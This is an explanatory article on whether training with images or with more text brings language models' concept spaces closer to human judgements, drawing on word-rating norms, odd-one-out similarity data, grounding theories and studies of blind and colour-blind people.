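# Do images or more text make AI models' concepts more human-like?

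## What is being compared, and how

Psychologists use "concept" to mean what a person knows about a kind of thing, such as that lemons are yellow and sour, or that hammers are heavy and drive nails. People judge some concepts to be similar (lemon and lime) and others to be very different (lemon and hammer). A concept space represents these judgements as distances, with more dissimilar concepts placed farther apart. Category and use explain much of the distance, as do the look, feel, smell and taste of things.

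Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have concept spaces too: researchers can work out which words a model treats as alike from its answers or from the numbers inside it. A text-only model acquires its space by learning to predict words in a vast amount of writing. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, so it may connect "lemon" with the appearance of lemons. Researchers call this linking of words to images during training visual grounding. The question is whether visual grounding brings a model's concept space closer to the human one than more text-only training would. In this literature, "human alignment" means closeness to human judgements on some stated measure. Elsewhere in AI research, the phrase often refers to safety or obedience.

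### Images, scale and instruction tuning

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once. Its developers may have added images to the training data, but they have probably also added text or parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They may also have changed the instruction tuning, a later stage of training on example requests and replies that teaches the model to answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Any of these changes could affect how the model judges concepts, so we can't isolate the effect of the images by comparing two models that differ in all of them.

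Comparisons of commercial models make it hard to separate the effect of images from other differences between the models. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared word ratings from GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which they treat as text-only, with ratings from GPT-4 and Gemini, which had images in their training data. But GPT-4 is a later and generally more capable model than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI has not published its parameter count, so nobody outside the company can correct for size.

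Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a better comparison. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, recorded image training, parameter count, amount of training text and instruction tuning as separate variables for 77 such models, and used regression to estimate what each contributes. A few of these models come with saved copies from successive stages of training, which show how much scores can change without images. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match to the human concept space, OLMo 7B, a text-only model, scored 0.179 before instruction tuning and 0.347 after its first stage. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.358 to 0.301 at the same step. Some of OLMo's gain may only mean that the tuned model had learned to answer the question it was given, not that its concepts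 had become more human-like.

### Four kinds of model

Text-only models include GPT-3.5, PaLM and OLMo, as well as older word vectors such as word2vec and fastText. Word vectors assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and they are still a useful baseline.

Contrastive image-text models follow the pattern of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. The text network in such a model is trained on captions and little else, so it differs from an ordinary language model in its training text as well as in the use of images. It also cannot answer questions, so researchers have to work from its vectors.

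A third design joins a vision encoder to an existing language model. The encoder, often CLIP's image network, produces vectors, and a small connecting network converts them into a form the language model can process alongside words. Developers then train the combined model further on images with text. This design is the most useful for the present question because the original language model is often still available, so researchers can give both models the same text and compare their answers. The two models also have nearly the same number of parameters. However, the language model has already formed its concepts from text before visual training begins, and that training is short by comparison. If developers freeze the language model's parameters during visual training, the combined model will answer purely verbal questions exactly as the original did, so the comparison cannot show any effect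 of images.

Some models learn from text and images together from the start, as Google says Gemini does. This gives images the best chance to shape concepts as they form, but there is no matching text-only model to compare against unless someone trains one, which is expensive at commercially relevant sizes.

The leading models of 2026 all accept images, so clean comparisons with text-only systems rely on older commercial models or on open-weight ones. Most of the open-weight models are much smaller than the leading ones. Studdiford and colleagues surveyed models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, and they warn that few of these were multimodal. If a text-only model doesn't match people in one of these studies, a far larger text-only model still might.

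### Ratings of single words

The simplest way to obtain a concept space is to ask people to rate words on a fixed set of scales. A word's average ratings on those scales are its position in the space. Researchers can then give a model the same instructions. Most of the human ratings come from two published collections, or norms.

*The Glasgow Norms* contain ratings of 5,553 English words on nine scales: arousal, valence (how pleasant a word is), dominance, concreteness, imageability, familiarity, age of acquisition, semantic size and gender association. About 33 people rated each word, and the same people rated it on all nine scales. The first three scales, which measure emotion, have nine points, and the others have seven. Imageability, or how easily a word calls up a mental image, is the scale most closely related to the senses, though it isn't specific to any one sense.

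A much larger collection, *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019), covers each sense separately. In it, 3,500 people rated 39,707 words from 0 to 5 on how much they experience each one through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body (the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, and the torso). Each word was rated by around 18 people on average. The raters agreed well. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between raters that has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.85 for head actions to 0.96 for taste. Sight was the strongest of the six senses for 74% of the words, and smell for under 1%. Many studies average over all the words in a list, most of which involve little smell or taste for a model to get right.

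Another limit of the Lancaster ratings is that they record how strongly people experience a thing through each sense, but not what the experience is like. Lynott and colleagues give "cloud" and "yellow" as examples of words with strong visual ratings for things that nobody can touch. The two words have similar ratings for sight and touch, yet a cloud does not look like yellow. A model could reproduce every visual rating by learning which sorts of words concern visible things, which it might well learn from text, without knowing which of those things look alike. Good agreement with the ratings is therefore only limited evidence that a model has human-like sensory knowledge, while poor agreement is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't.

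### Odd-one-out choices

The other method is to ask people directly how alike things are. They can rate pairs for similarity, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of things (1,854 objects make 1.7 million pairs), and one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. In the odd-one-out task, people see three items and pick the one least like the other two. This requires no rating scale, and the third item gives a context for comparing the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) show why context is useful with the example of a tomato in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. Next to milk and a table, a tomato goes with the milk because both are food. Next to lipstick and a rock, it may go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

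Most work of this kind draws on THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects with 26,107 photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three of these objects, collected from 12,340 people. These choices cover under half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, so a statistical model has to estimate the rest.

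People in this task chose between photographs, one per object, without names or captions. A text-only model can receive only the names. If the photograph of an apple shows a green one, people may sort it with other green things, but someone who read only the word "apple" would have no reason to, however much they knew about apples. Some of the gap between text-only models and the THINGS choices must therefore come from this difference in materials rather than from missing concepts. A vision-language model can receive either the words or the pictures. With the pictures, it may simply see that two objects are red, but with words alone it has to have stored that fact.

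### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues turned the choices into a concept space with a method called sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. It gives every object a vector x of non-negative numbers, each one saying how much of some property the object has. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors: multiply the two numbers on each dimension, then add up the results. For three objects i, j and k, the probability that a person keeps i and j together, and so rejects k, is

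P(i and j together) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

The exponential turns similarities into positive weights, and dividing by their sum makes the three probabilities add to one. A pair that is much more alike than the other two is chosen nearly every time, but the choice is uncertain when the similarities are close. This uncertainty allows for differences between people and for one person answering differently at different times.

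For example, suppose there are only two dimensions, "red" and "edible", and a strawberry is (1.5, 1), a fire engine (1.5, 0) and a banana (0, 1). The dot product for strawberry and fire engine is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 2.25. If we delete "red", as if the model had never learned the colours of things, only the "edible" values are left to multiply, and the dot product falls to 1 × 0 = 0.

| Pair kept together | Odd one out | Similarity with "red" | Probability with "red" | Similarity without "red" | Probability without "red" |
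|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry, fire engine | banana | 2.25 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.21 |
| strawberry, banana | fire engine | 1 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.58 |
| fire engine, banana | strawberry | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.21 |

Removing one sensory dimension changes the most likely odd one out from the banana to the fire engine, even though the model's information about what is edible is unchanged. Text-only models may not lack such dimensions, since plenty of text mentions that fire engines are red. Less likely answers also still turn up often (the banana has a probability of 0.21), so a single triplet reveals very little, and locating a missing dimension takes thousands of them.

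With real data, nobody chooses the dimensions in advance. The fitting procedure looks for the vectors that make the observed choices most probable, after subtracting a penalty proportional to the sum of all the entries. The penalty drives small entries to zero, so each object keeps only the properties that affect people's choices. Zheng and colleagues began with 90 dimensions and 1.45 million choices. 49 dimensions remained, with a median of 14 above zero per object. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at which objects score high on it. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes this first human set in detail. Some dimensions concern category ("animal-related") and others appearance ("colourful").

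When Hebart and colleagues refitted the model to the full 4.70 million choices, the number of dimensions rose to 66. Several of the new dimensions came from splitting older ones, such as one that had mixed "plant-related" with "green". The extra data did not improve accuracy in predicting people's choices (64.1%, against 64.6% before), but predictions of similarity within a category, such as between two animals, improved on seven of eight separate sets of ratings. The dimensions may not be an exact list of what is in people's heads, because only about 39 of the roughly 49 dimensions matched closely between any two runs of the original procedure from different random starting points.

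### Reading a model's concept space

Researchers can collect a model's judgements by giving it the same tasks as people, or they can use its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally when it processes a word. Activations do not depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, which helps with models that have had no instruction tuning. But a large model has dozens of layers, and it is not obvious which one holds its knowledge of a concept. Studdiford and colleagues chose judgements for this reason, and because giving people and models the same test makes the comparison fairer. Their tasks still differed slightly. People had picked the odd one out of three photographs, while each model saw a target word and chose which of two others was more similar to it, about 35,000 times over 128 of the THINGS objects. The researchers checked that the two forms of the task give comparable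 similarity spaces.

### Comparing two spaces

Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure for comparing human and model ratings on one scale at a time. It ranks the words by the human ratings and again by the model's, then calculates how well the two rankings agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Because only the order matters, a model that rated every word two points too high for smell would still get a perfect score.

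Whole spaces need a different treatment, because their axes have no fixed meaning. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, observe that training the same algorithm twice on the same data will give a vector for "cat" that points in a different direction each time. The relations between "cat" and everything else do carry over, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares those relations. It tabulates the distances between all pairs of items in each space, then correlates the two tables. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with pasta, noodles and roses. Pasta and roses may both rate high for smell, but pasta will be nearer to noodles in a table that also includes taste and appearance. RSA tests whether the same is true in the model's table.

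Procrustes analysis keeps the points themselves. It shifts, rotates and rescales the model's space until its points lie as close as possible to the human ones, then measures what is left over:

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain after fitting) / (squared distances of the human points from their own centre)

An R² of 1 means the two spaces have the same shape. An R² of 0 means the model's points do no better than putting every object in the middle.

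RSA and Procrustes R² were highly correlated across the 77 models in Studdiford and colleagues' study, but they can differ when a particular dimension is lost, as the invented example shows. With both dimensions, the distances are 1 between strawberry and fire engine, 1.5 between strawberry and banana, and 1.8 between fire engine and banana. Without "red", they become 1, 0 and 1. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances is 0, while Procrustes R² is 0.48. The example has only three objects, but in larger samples too, scores from different measures are not on a common scale, so a change of 0.05 in one may mean more or less than 0.05 in the other.

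The choice of items has at least as large an effect. Zheng and colleagues compared their vectors, fitted to human choices, with older vectors built from text. Both sorted objects into 23 categories with 84.6% accuracy. But in predicting similarities among 48 objects, each from a different category, the correlation with people was 0.90 for the vectors from human choices and 0.39 for the text vectors. The comparison favoured the vectors from human choices, because only they had been fitted to odd-one-out choices (on other objects). Today's language models are also far better than those text vectors. Still, images will add little on a test that mostly requires knowing categories, such as that a zucchini is a vegetable. A model that lacks knowledge of colour or texture can still get a high overall score on a varied set of objects, because the score depends so much on category.

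### The human ceiling

The human ceiling, or noise ceiling, is the best score a model can get given that people disagree with one another. Zheng and colleagues estimated it by showing the same triplets to many people. On average, 67.3% of them gave the most popular answer, so a model can be right at most 67.3% of the time, by always choosing that answer. Guessing is right 33.3% of the time. The team's 49 dimensions reached 63.7%, about nine tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and the best of the text vectors reached 49.3%, a little under half of the way.

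The ceiling depends on whether it measures agreement between people or the consistency of one person. In the later data of Hebart and colleagues, the ceiling between people was about 68%, but people who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86% of the time. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so memory may have raised that figure. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled choices seems to come from stable differences between individuals, which a model of the average person will miss however good its concepts are.

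For word ratings, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings correlate with individual people's ratings as strongly as those people's ratings correlate with one another. This standard is modest because averaging cancels individual quirks, so a model whose ratings closely match the average can agree with a given person better than a second person would. A model that "reaches human level" on this test may still be some way from the average, which the norms estimate much more precisely than any one person's ratings do.

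## Arguments that text is or is not enough

Long before large language models existed, psychologists and philosophers disagreed about how much language can convey about how things look and feel. Their theories make different predictions about how close a text-only model could come to the human ceiling, and for which kinds of concept.

### Concepts as re-enacted perception

A theory of human memory gives one reason to expect gaps. Barsalou (1999) argued in *Perceptual symbol systems* that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive. When someone sees a lemon, visual areas of the brain respond to its colour and shape. Attention picks out part of that response, such as the yellow, and memory stores it. Thinking about lemons later partly reactivates the same areas, which Barsalou calls a simulation. His theory also covers movements, such as lifting, and inner states, such as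 hunger.

Barsalou contrasted this with theories in which the mind translates perceptions into amodal symbols, which don't resemble the perceptions that produced them. A list of features for "chair" (seat, back, legs) is an example. Amodal symbols are as arbitrary as words. The word "blue" is no more like the word "green" than it is like the word "red", and amodal symbols likewise don't capture how similar the colours are. Barsalou also cited evidence that damage to the visual system can disrupt people's knowledge of things they know mainly by sight, such as birds.

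He concluded that computers should not be able to have human concepts, because they lack human senses and bodies. If he is right, a text-only model's concepts should have gaps wherever people rely on perception or action. Training on photographs might narrow the visual gaps, but the model still could not handle or taste anything.

The argument from arbitrary symbols is weaker against learned vectors than against lists of features. Barsalou extended it to many neural networks, arguing that they start from random numbers and so end up with arbitrary internal states. But even if each vector's direction is arbitrary, the distances between vectors need not be, so "blue" can still be closer to "green" than to "red". Whether it is depends on what the model learned, so the disagreement is about how much perceptual information text contains.

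### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, not just to the people who interpret its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on what they know of the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way, even if they could also read all of Chinese literature.

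Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. A learner who can recognise horses and stripes by sight can then understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra without having seen one before. So his argument doesn't require a picture for every concept. If it applies to models, a fairly small amount of visual grounding might help them with many concepts.

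Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar case against language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each linking an expression to what a speaker wants to communicate with it, usually something about the world outside language. A text-only model is trained on the expressions but never on what speakers want to communicate with them.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It notices that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar sentences, but it has never seen either and could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it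 has no idea what she is talking about.

Bender and Koller argue that no amount of extra text would help, and neither would a large set of photographs with no link to the text, although photographs paired with text could supply some of what is missing. They asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the bear question and got a useless reply. Chatbots have since become much better at giving practical advice. This weakens the prediction that a learner of text alone would be detectable in conversation, but it doesn't show that such a learner could identify a coconut.

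The octopus can learn which words are alike, which is the most important part of the story for concept spaces. Bender and Koller accept that language models capture similarity between words, but they call it only a weak reflection of meaning. Their argument is therefore compatible with an octopus whose similarity judgements match human ones perfectly.

### How word statistics carry a colour

Supporters of distributional semantics, the study of word meaning through the contexts in which words occur, argue that text contains perceptual information. People write about a world they perceive, so their perceptions influence which words appear together. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compare the problem to reconstructing the perceptual world of a dead planet's inhabitants from nothing but a huge archive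 of their text. Any perceptual information that a text-only model recovers must have been in its text, but a failure to recover it is weaker evidence that the text lacks it, because a better learner might have found more.

Suppose that no sentence in the archive states that crimson resembles scarlet. We can count how often each colour word occurs near a few other words (the numbers are invented):

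| | blood | sunset | velvet | lagoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crimson | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| scarlet | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| turquoise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are, whatever their lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

For crimson and scarlet, the dot product is 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 54, and the lengths are √61 and √50, so the cosine is 0.98. For crimson and turquoise, it is 0.20. The two reds have similar vectors because writers saw blood and sunsets and chose similar words for them. The calculation doesn't require a sentence that contains both "crimson" and "scarlet", or any information about what either colour looks like.

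A language model doesn't build a table like this, but learning to predict words has a similar effect. If the same words tend to surround "crimson" and "scarlet", the model can make good predictions for both by giving them similar vectors.

The same example shows how the method can go wrong. If we add a column for "fever" in which scarlet scores 20 and the other two score 0, the cosine for crimson and scarlet drops from 0.98 to 0.33. The two reds now score as much less similar because of the name of a disease, scarlet fever, even though their colours haven't changed.

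Real text does contain some of this colour structure. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared 18 common colour words with a colour space in which distance approximates the difference people see. Their simplest vectors came from pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

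PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

These vectors had a correlation of 0.17 with the colour space when built from neighbours up to three words away. FastText reached 0.23, and the best layer of BERT, an early large language model, reached 0.26 when it processed the colour words in real sentences. These figures are Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is usually lower than Spearman's, but the match is still far from complete. Colour words that often occur in fixed combinations matched less well, consistent with the fever example.

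Text also contains information about how objects look. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan measured whether the vector for an animal such as "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers", and made similar comparisons for shape and colour. The resulting similarities between animals correlated with sighted people's judgements of texture, shape and colour. The paper was a reply to a study of blind people, who also know a good deal about how animals look.

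A commentary printed with Barsalou's article went much further, arguing that adding sensory information to latent semantic analysis, an early method of deriving word vectors from text, could make only a small difference. It noted that the method already passed college-level multiple-choice tests and scored within the adult range on vocabulary tests. But those tests measure verbal knowledge, and a model might do well on them while capturing little about colour or texture. The text vectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, for instance, captured categories well but were much weaker on similarities across them.

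### What people leave unsaid

People don't write down everything they see. Almost every dog has four legs, but hardly anyone writes "four-legged dog". Bender and Koller use this example to show that how often words appear in text may not match how common things are in the world. Writers mention unusual things more readily, so text may explicitly mention three-legged dogs more often than four-legged ones.

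People don't always mention a property that is easy to name. English speakers generally agree on what to call an animal's colour, yet Lewis and colleagues found much less information about colour than about shape in their word vectors. The psychologist Simon De Deyn and his co-authors compared text with word associations, the words that come to people's minds when they see a cue word. Someone who would never bother to write "yellow banana" may well think of "yellow" when they see "banana". Adding visual and emotional features improved models built from text more than models built from associations, as we would expect if ordinary writing omits some of what people know.

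However, a fact that people seldom state may still appear often enough in billions of sentences, or follow from facts they do state. A possible compromise is that text is enough in principle, but images provide the same structure with less data. One captioned photograph of a banana shows its colour, shape and rough size, whereas a reader has to piece them together from scattered remarks. If this view is right, images should help most when a model is small or has seen little text about something, and the benefit should shrink as the amount of text grows.

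Abdou and colleagues found that larger language models matched the colour space better than smaller ones. This fits the compromise but does not show that the improvement would continue to human level. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch comes from the text or from the models. The compromise is also hard to test, because its defenders could blame any gap in an existing model on too little text. Researchers need to vary images and the amount of text separately and see whether the advantage of images disappears.

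### Similarity and reference

Much of the debate confuses two claims about text-only models. One is that their concepts could have the same similarity structure as human concepts. The other is that their words could refer to things, so that "red" means red and not some other colour with the same relations to its neighbours. Harnad made a related distinction between discrimination (judging how alike two things are) and identification (recognising what something is). A person can see that two unfamiliar animals look alike without knowing what either one is.

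The similarities between concepts don't settle what each concept refers to. Suppose, for example, that red and orange are 1 unit apart, orange and yellow are 1 apart, and red and yellow are 2 apart. Someone who knows only these distances can work out that orange lies in the middle, but not which end is red. If they had red and yellow the wrong way round, all three distances would stay the same, so representational similarity analysis would still give them a perfect score.

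A full vocabulary is less symmetrical, because red also has relations to blood and yellow to lemons. A few known links between words and images may then be enough to work out many others. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues in which a program had separate vectors for words and images, and a few correct pairings between them. Given two new words and two new images, the program chose the pairing that best preserved their similarities to the words and images already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with around 21 known pairings and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports Harnad's idea that a small grounded vocabulary can extend to other words. But the program needed image vectors and some correct pairings, and a text-only model has neither.

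Experiments on concept spaces test only the claim about similarity. Odd-one-out choices, RSA and Procrustes analysis all concern how alike things are. Word ratings require slightly more, because the model has to connect "coffee" with smell in particular, but it can learn from text how the words "coffee" and "smell" are related. None of these tasks requires the model to recognise the smell of coffee.

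A test of reference would need something outside language. Bender and Koller give the example of asking how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. A text-only model can't receive the photograph, so it would fail however human-like its concept space was. How closely a model matches human similarity judgements would neither confirm nor refute the octopus argument.

### Predictions for different kinds of concept

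The other arguments do lead to predictions about similarity, but their proponents did not spell these out for each kind of concept. The table therefore extends their reasoning to the dimensions that researchers have since measured. Even Barsalou's theory gives no reason to expect images to help much with abstract concepts, because he explains these through inner experience as well as physical events.

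| Dimensions | Concepts re-enact perception and action | Language already carries perceptual structure | Text suffices, but images save data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual (colour, shape) | Text-only models fall short even with much more text; images help | Text-only models come close; images add little | Images help most when text is scarce, and the benefit shrinks as text grows |
| Other senses (touch, smell, taste) | Gaps remain with or without images | Text-only models come close where people write enough about the sensation | More text narrows the gaps; images help only where appearance is a clue to the sensation |
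| Motor (use of the hands, feet and mouth) | Gaps remain, because the model has no body | Text-only models come close where people describe the actions | More text narrows the gaps; images help where they show how people use things |
| Abstract (such as justice or truth) | Some gaps remain, because the model lacks inner experience; images help little | Text-only models come close without images | Text is enough, and images save little |

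## What people without sight or colour vision know

People blind from birth have never seen a colour, but they hear and read about colours all their lives. Their knowledge of how things look gives some idea of how much a learner who cannot see can pick up from language. Colour-blind people provide a milder version of the same natural experiment, because most of them see some colours but have trouble telling certain others apart, usually red and green.

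### The colour circle

When sighted people judge how alike colours are, the colours fit on a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Researchers recover this circle with multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them match the judged dissimilarities as closely as possible. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, applied this method to people's rankings of all possible pairs of nine colours.

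When the colour-blind participants saw the colours, their colour circle collapsed along the red–green dimension, but they produced the full circle when they had only the names. They knew that "red" and "green" name very different colours even though the two looked alike to them, and they most likely learned this from how other people talk.

All the totally blind participants fell outside the range of the sighted ones. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (Marmor, 1978) describes an early report of the experiment, with 14 sighted, 11 colour-blind and 6 blind people. The blind group separated warm colours from cool ones but otherwise put them in almost no order.

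Marmor repeated the task with 48 students: 16 blind from early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at about 15 on average, and 16 sighted. This time all three groups produced a colour circle, though the early-blind group swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet. Ten of the early-blind students said they had not thought of a rainbow or colour wheel, and their judgements also formed a circle. They remembered learning about colours from chance conversations about things such as rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. The words "crimson" and "scarlet" acquire similar word vectors in much the same way, although the students could also ask questions.

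But students differed widely in how well their group's circle fitted their judgements. It accounted for more than half of the variation for each of the 16 sighted students, but for only 7 of the 16 early-blind students, and for one of those the figure was 8%. Students with higher verbal IQ scores tended to fit their group's circle better, so a sample of six could easily have missed the people who knew most.

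Armin Saysani took up the same question in his thesis, *How the Blind "See" Colour* (2017). Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that his later papers with colleagues, from 2018 and 2021, also support a colour similarity space shared by blind and sighted adults. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (2019), Saysani asked people to match tones to named colours. Blind people chose much as sighted people did, except that they did not separate red from green.

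### What animals look like

People describe animals' appearance less systematically than they describe colours, whose names are a small and much-discussed set. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 congenitally blind adults with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards bearing the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The more often a group put two animals in the same pile, the more similar they were rated, which gave each group a table of similarities for each property.

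| Property | Blind group with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The first three columns are correlations, averaged over individuals in the second and third. The last column is higher when sighted people used few different words for their piles and agreed on them. Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape, which was the hardest property to put into words, and least about colour, which was the easiest. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than learning it mainly by remembering descriptions. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings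 and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants answered that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while nearly all the sighted ones answered that they have skin. In an odd-one-out task on shape, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot from parrot, ostrich and giraffe, presumably because the other two are tall and long-necked. Among blind people, 63% picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. We would expect this from a concept space that captures category but only part of shape, and an average over easier triplets would hide the missing shape information.

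But people may seldom mention a property even when it is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues considered this explanation for the colour result but knew of no evidence for it. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) then analysed collections of text and stated their conclusion in the title of their letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, the poor result for colour is due more to sighted people seldom mentioning animals' typical colours than to how blind people learn.

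In their reply, Lewis and colleagues defended word statistics as a source of this knowledge. They found some information about appearance in word vectors, and showed that the vectors also contain much of the animal classification from which blind people might be inferring the rest. They also tested words for light, such as "twinkle" and "flare". Blind and sighted people's judgements of these words correlated at 0.90, while the vectors correlated at 0.59 with sighted people's judgements and 0.63 with blind people's.

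In *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny agreed that language is probably a key source of what blind people know. But on every property, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors, which also led to errors no person made, such as giving goldfish feathers. The vectors matched people on shape but not on texture, although blind and sighted people agreed well about both. So the information these simple models extracted from text does not fully account for blind people's knowledge, though a better model might extract more.

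### Knowing a colour and using it

A blind person can know an object's colour without using it to judge similarity. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind and sighted people's similarity judgements for common objects correlated at above 0.88, but blind people took colour into account less, even those who correctly reported that bananas are yellow. A language model could likewise answer every question about objects' colours while colour still had too little weight in its concept space.

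Conversely, blind people may not know an arbitrary fact about colour but still understand what colours are for. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study in which Judy Kim and others asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about the colours of objects. Hauptman and colleagues report that only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted participants did. Yet both groups had similar intuitions about which things vary in colour. For instance, they thought two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars.

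Blind and sighted people may also use different parts of the brain to make similar judgements. The Harvard Gazette (2019) reported that the neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza and his colleagues scanned blind and sighted volunteers while they answered questions about colours and other things. In people born blind, "red" produced activity in the same areas as "justice". Caramazza thinks these areas hold information that people obtain through language, though he called the evidence far from definitive. If he is right, Barsalou's account may apply to how sighted people think of red, while blind people learn many of the same relations between colours through language.

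### Language models beside blind people

In two studies from Johns Hopkins University, models answered the same questions as blind and sighted people. Akshi, Pernell and colleagues (2024), in *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, described scenes in words and asked how likely someone would be to see or hear a particular thing. They varied its distance, from right beside the observer to a block away, its size and other properties, and whether the observer glanced or stared. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, and the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4's estimates changed with size, distance and duration much as people's did. But both models underestimated what people can perceive, an error that a correlation would not reveal.

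Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects has. Few people would ever have read an answer to this question. The researchers paired objects of similar shape. In each pair, many colours would be useful for one object (a fairy tale book, fruit candies) and pointless or distracting for the other (an instruction manual, painkillers).

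The average blind person's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for the average sighted person. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with those of the average person in either group. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from them. The differences within pairs are a stricter test, because they remove what the two objects share. On this test, blind and sighted people still agreed (0.51). GPT-4 was closer to blind people (0.60), who had also learned about colour without seeing it, than to sighted people (0.23). The correlation with sighted people was too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 pairs.

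Both studies describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas Xu and colleagues count it among the models with images in their training data. The version that Hauptman and colleagues used accepted only text, but OpenAI may still have trained it on images. If so, its success is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

### Colour-blind people and colour metaphors

Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using GPT-3.5. In *Statistical or Embodied?*, they compared the model with colour-seeing and colour-blind adults, using preregistered surveys, which they planned before collecting the data. Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, reports that more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 with colour blindness chose the best and worst match for various words from a dozen colours, and that the researchers asked GPT-3.5 each question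 over 100 times. Many of the words, such as "math", the number three and the invented word "gricker", have no standard colour.

For any given word, around 20% to 40% of people in both the colour-blind and colour-seeing groups chose the same colour, compared with 8% by chance. People most often chose blue for "math" and grey for "gricker". GPT-3.5 was also very consistent. It agreed about "math" but overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker". Overall, the two groups of people shared more associations with each other than either did with the model.

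GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers asked it to reverse an association. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", while the model chose purple. It also often failed to explain unfamiliar colour metaphors coherently. The researchers also surveyed painters, who were the most likely to explain such metaphors through experience of colour.

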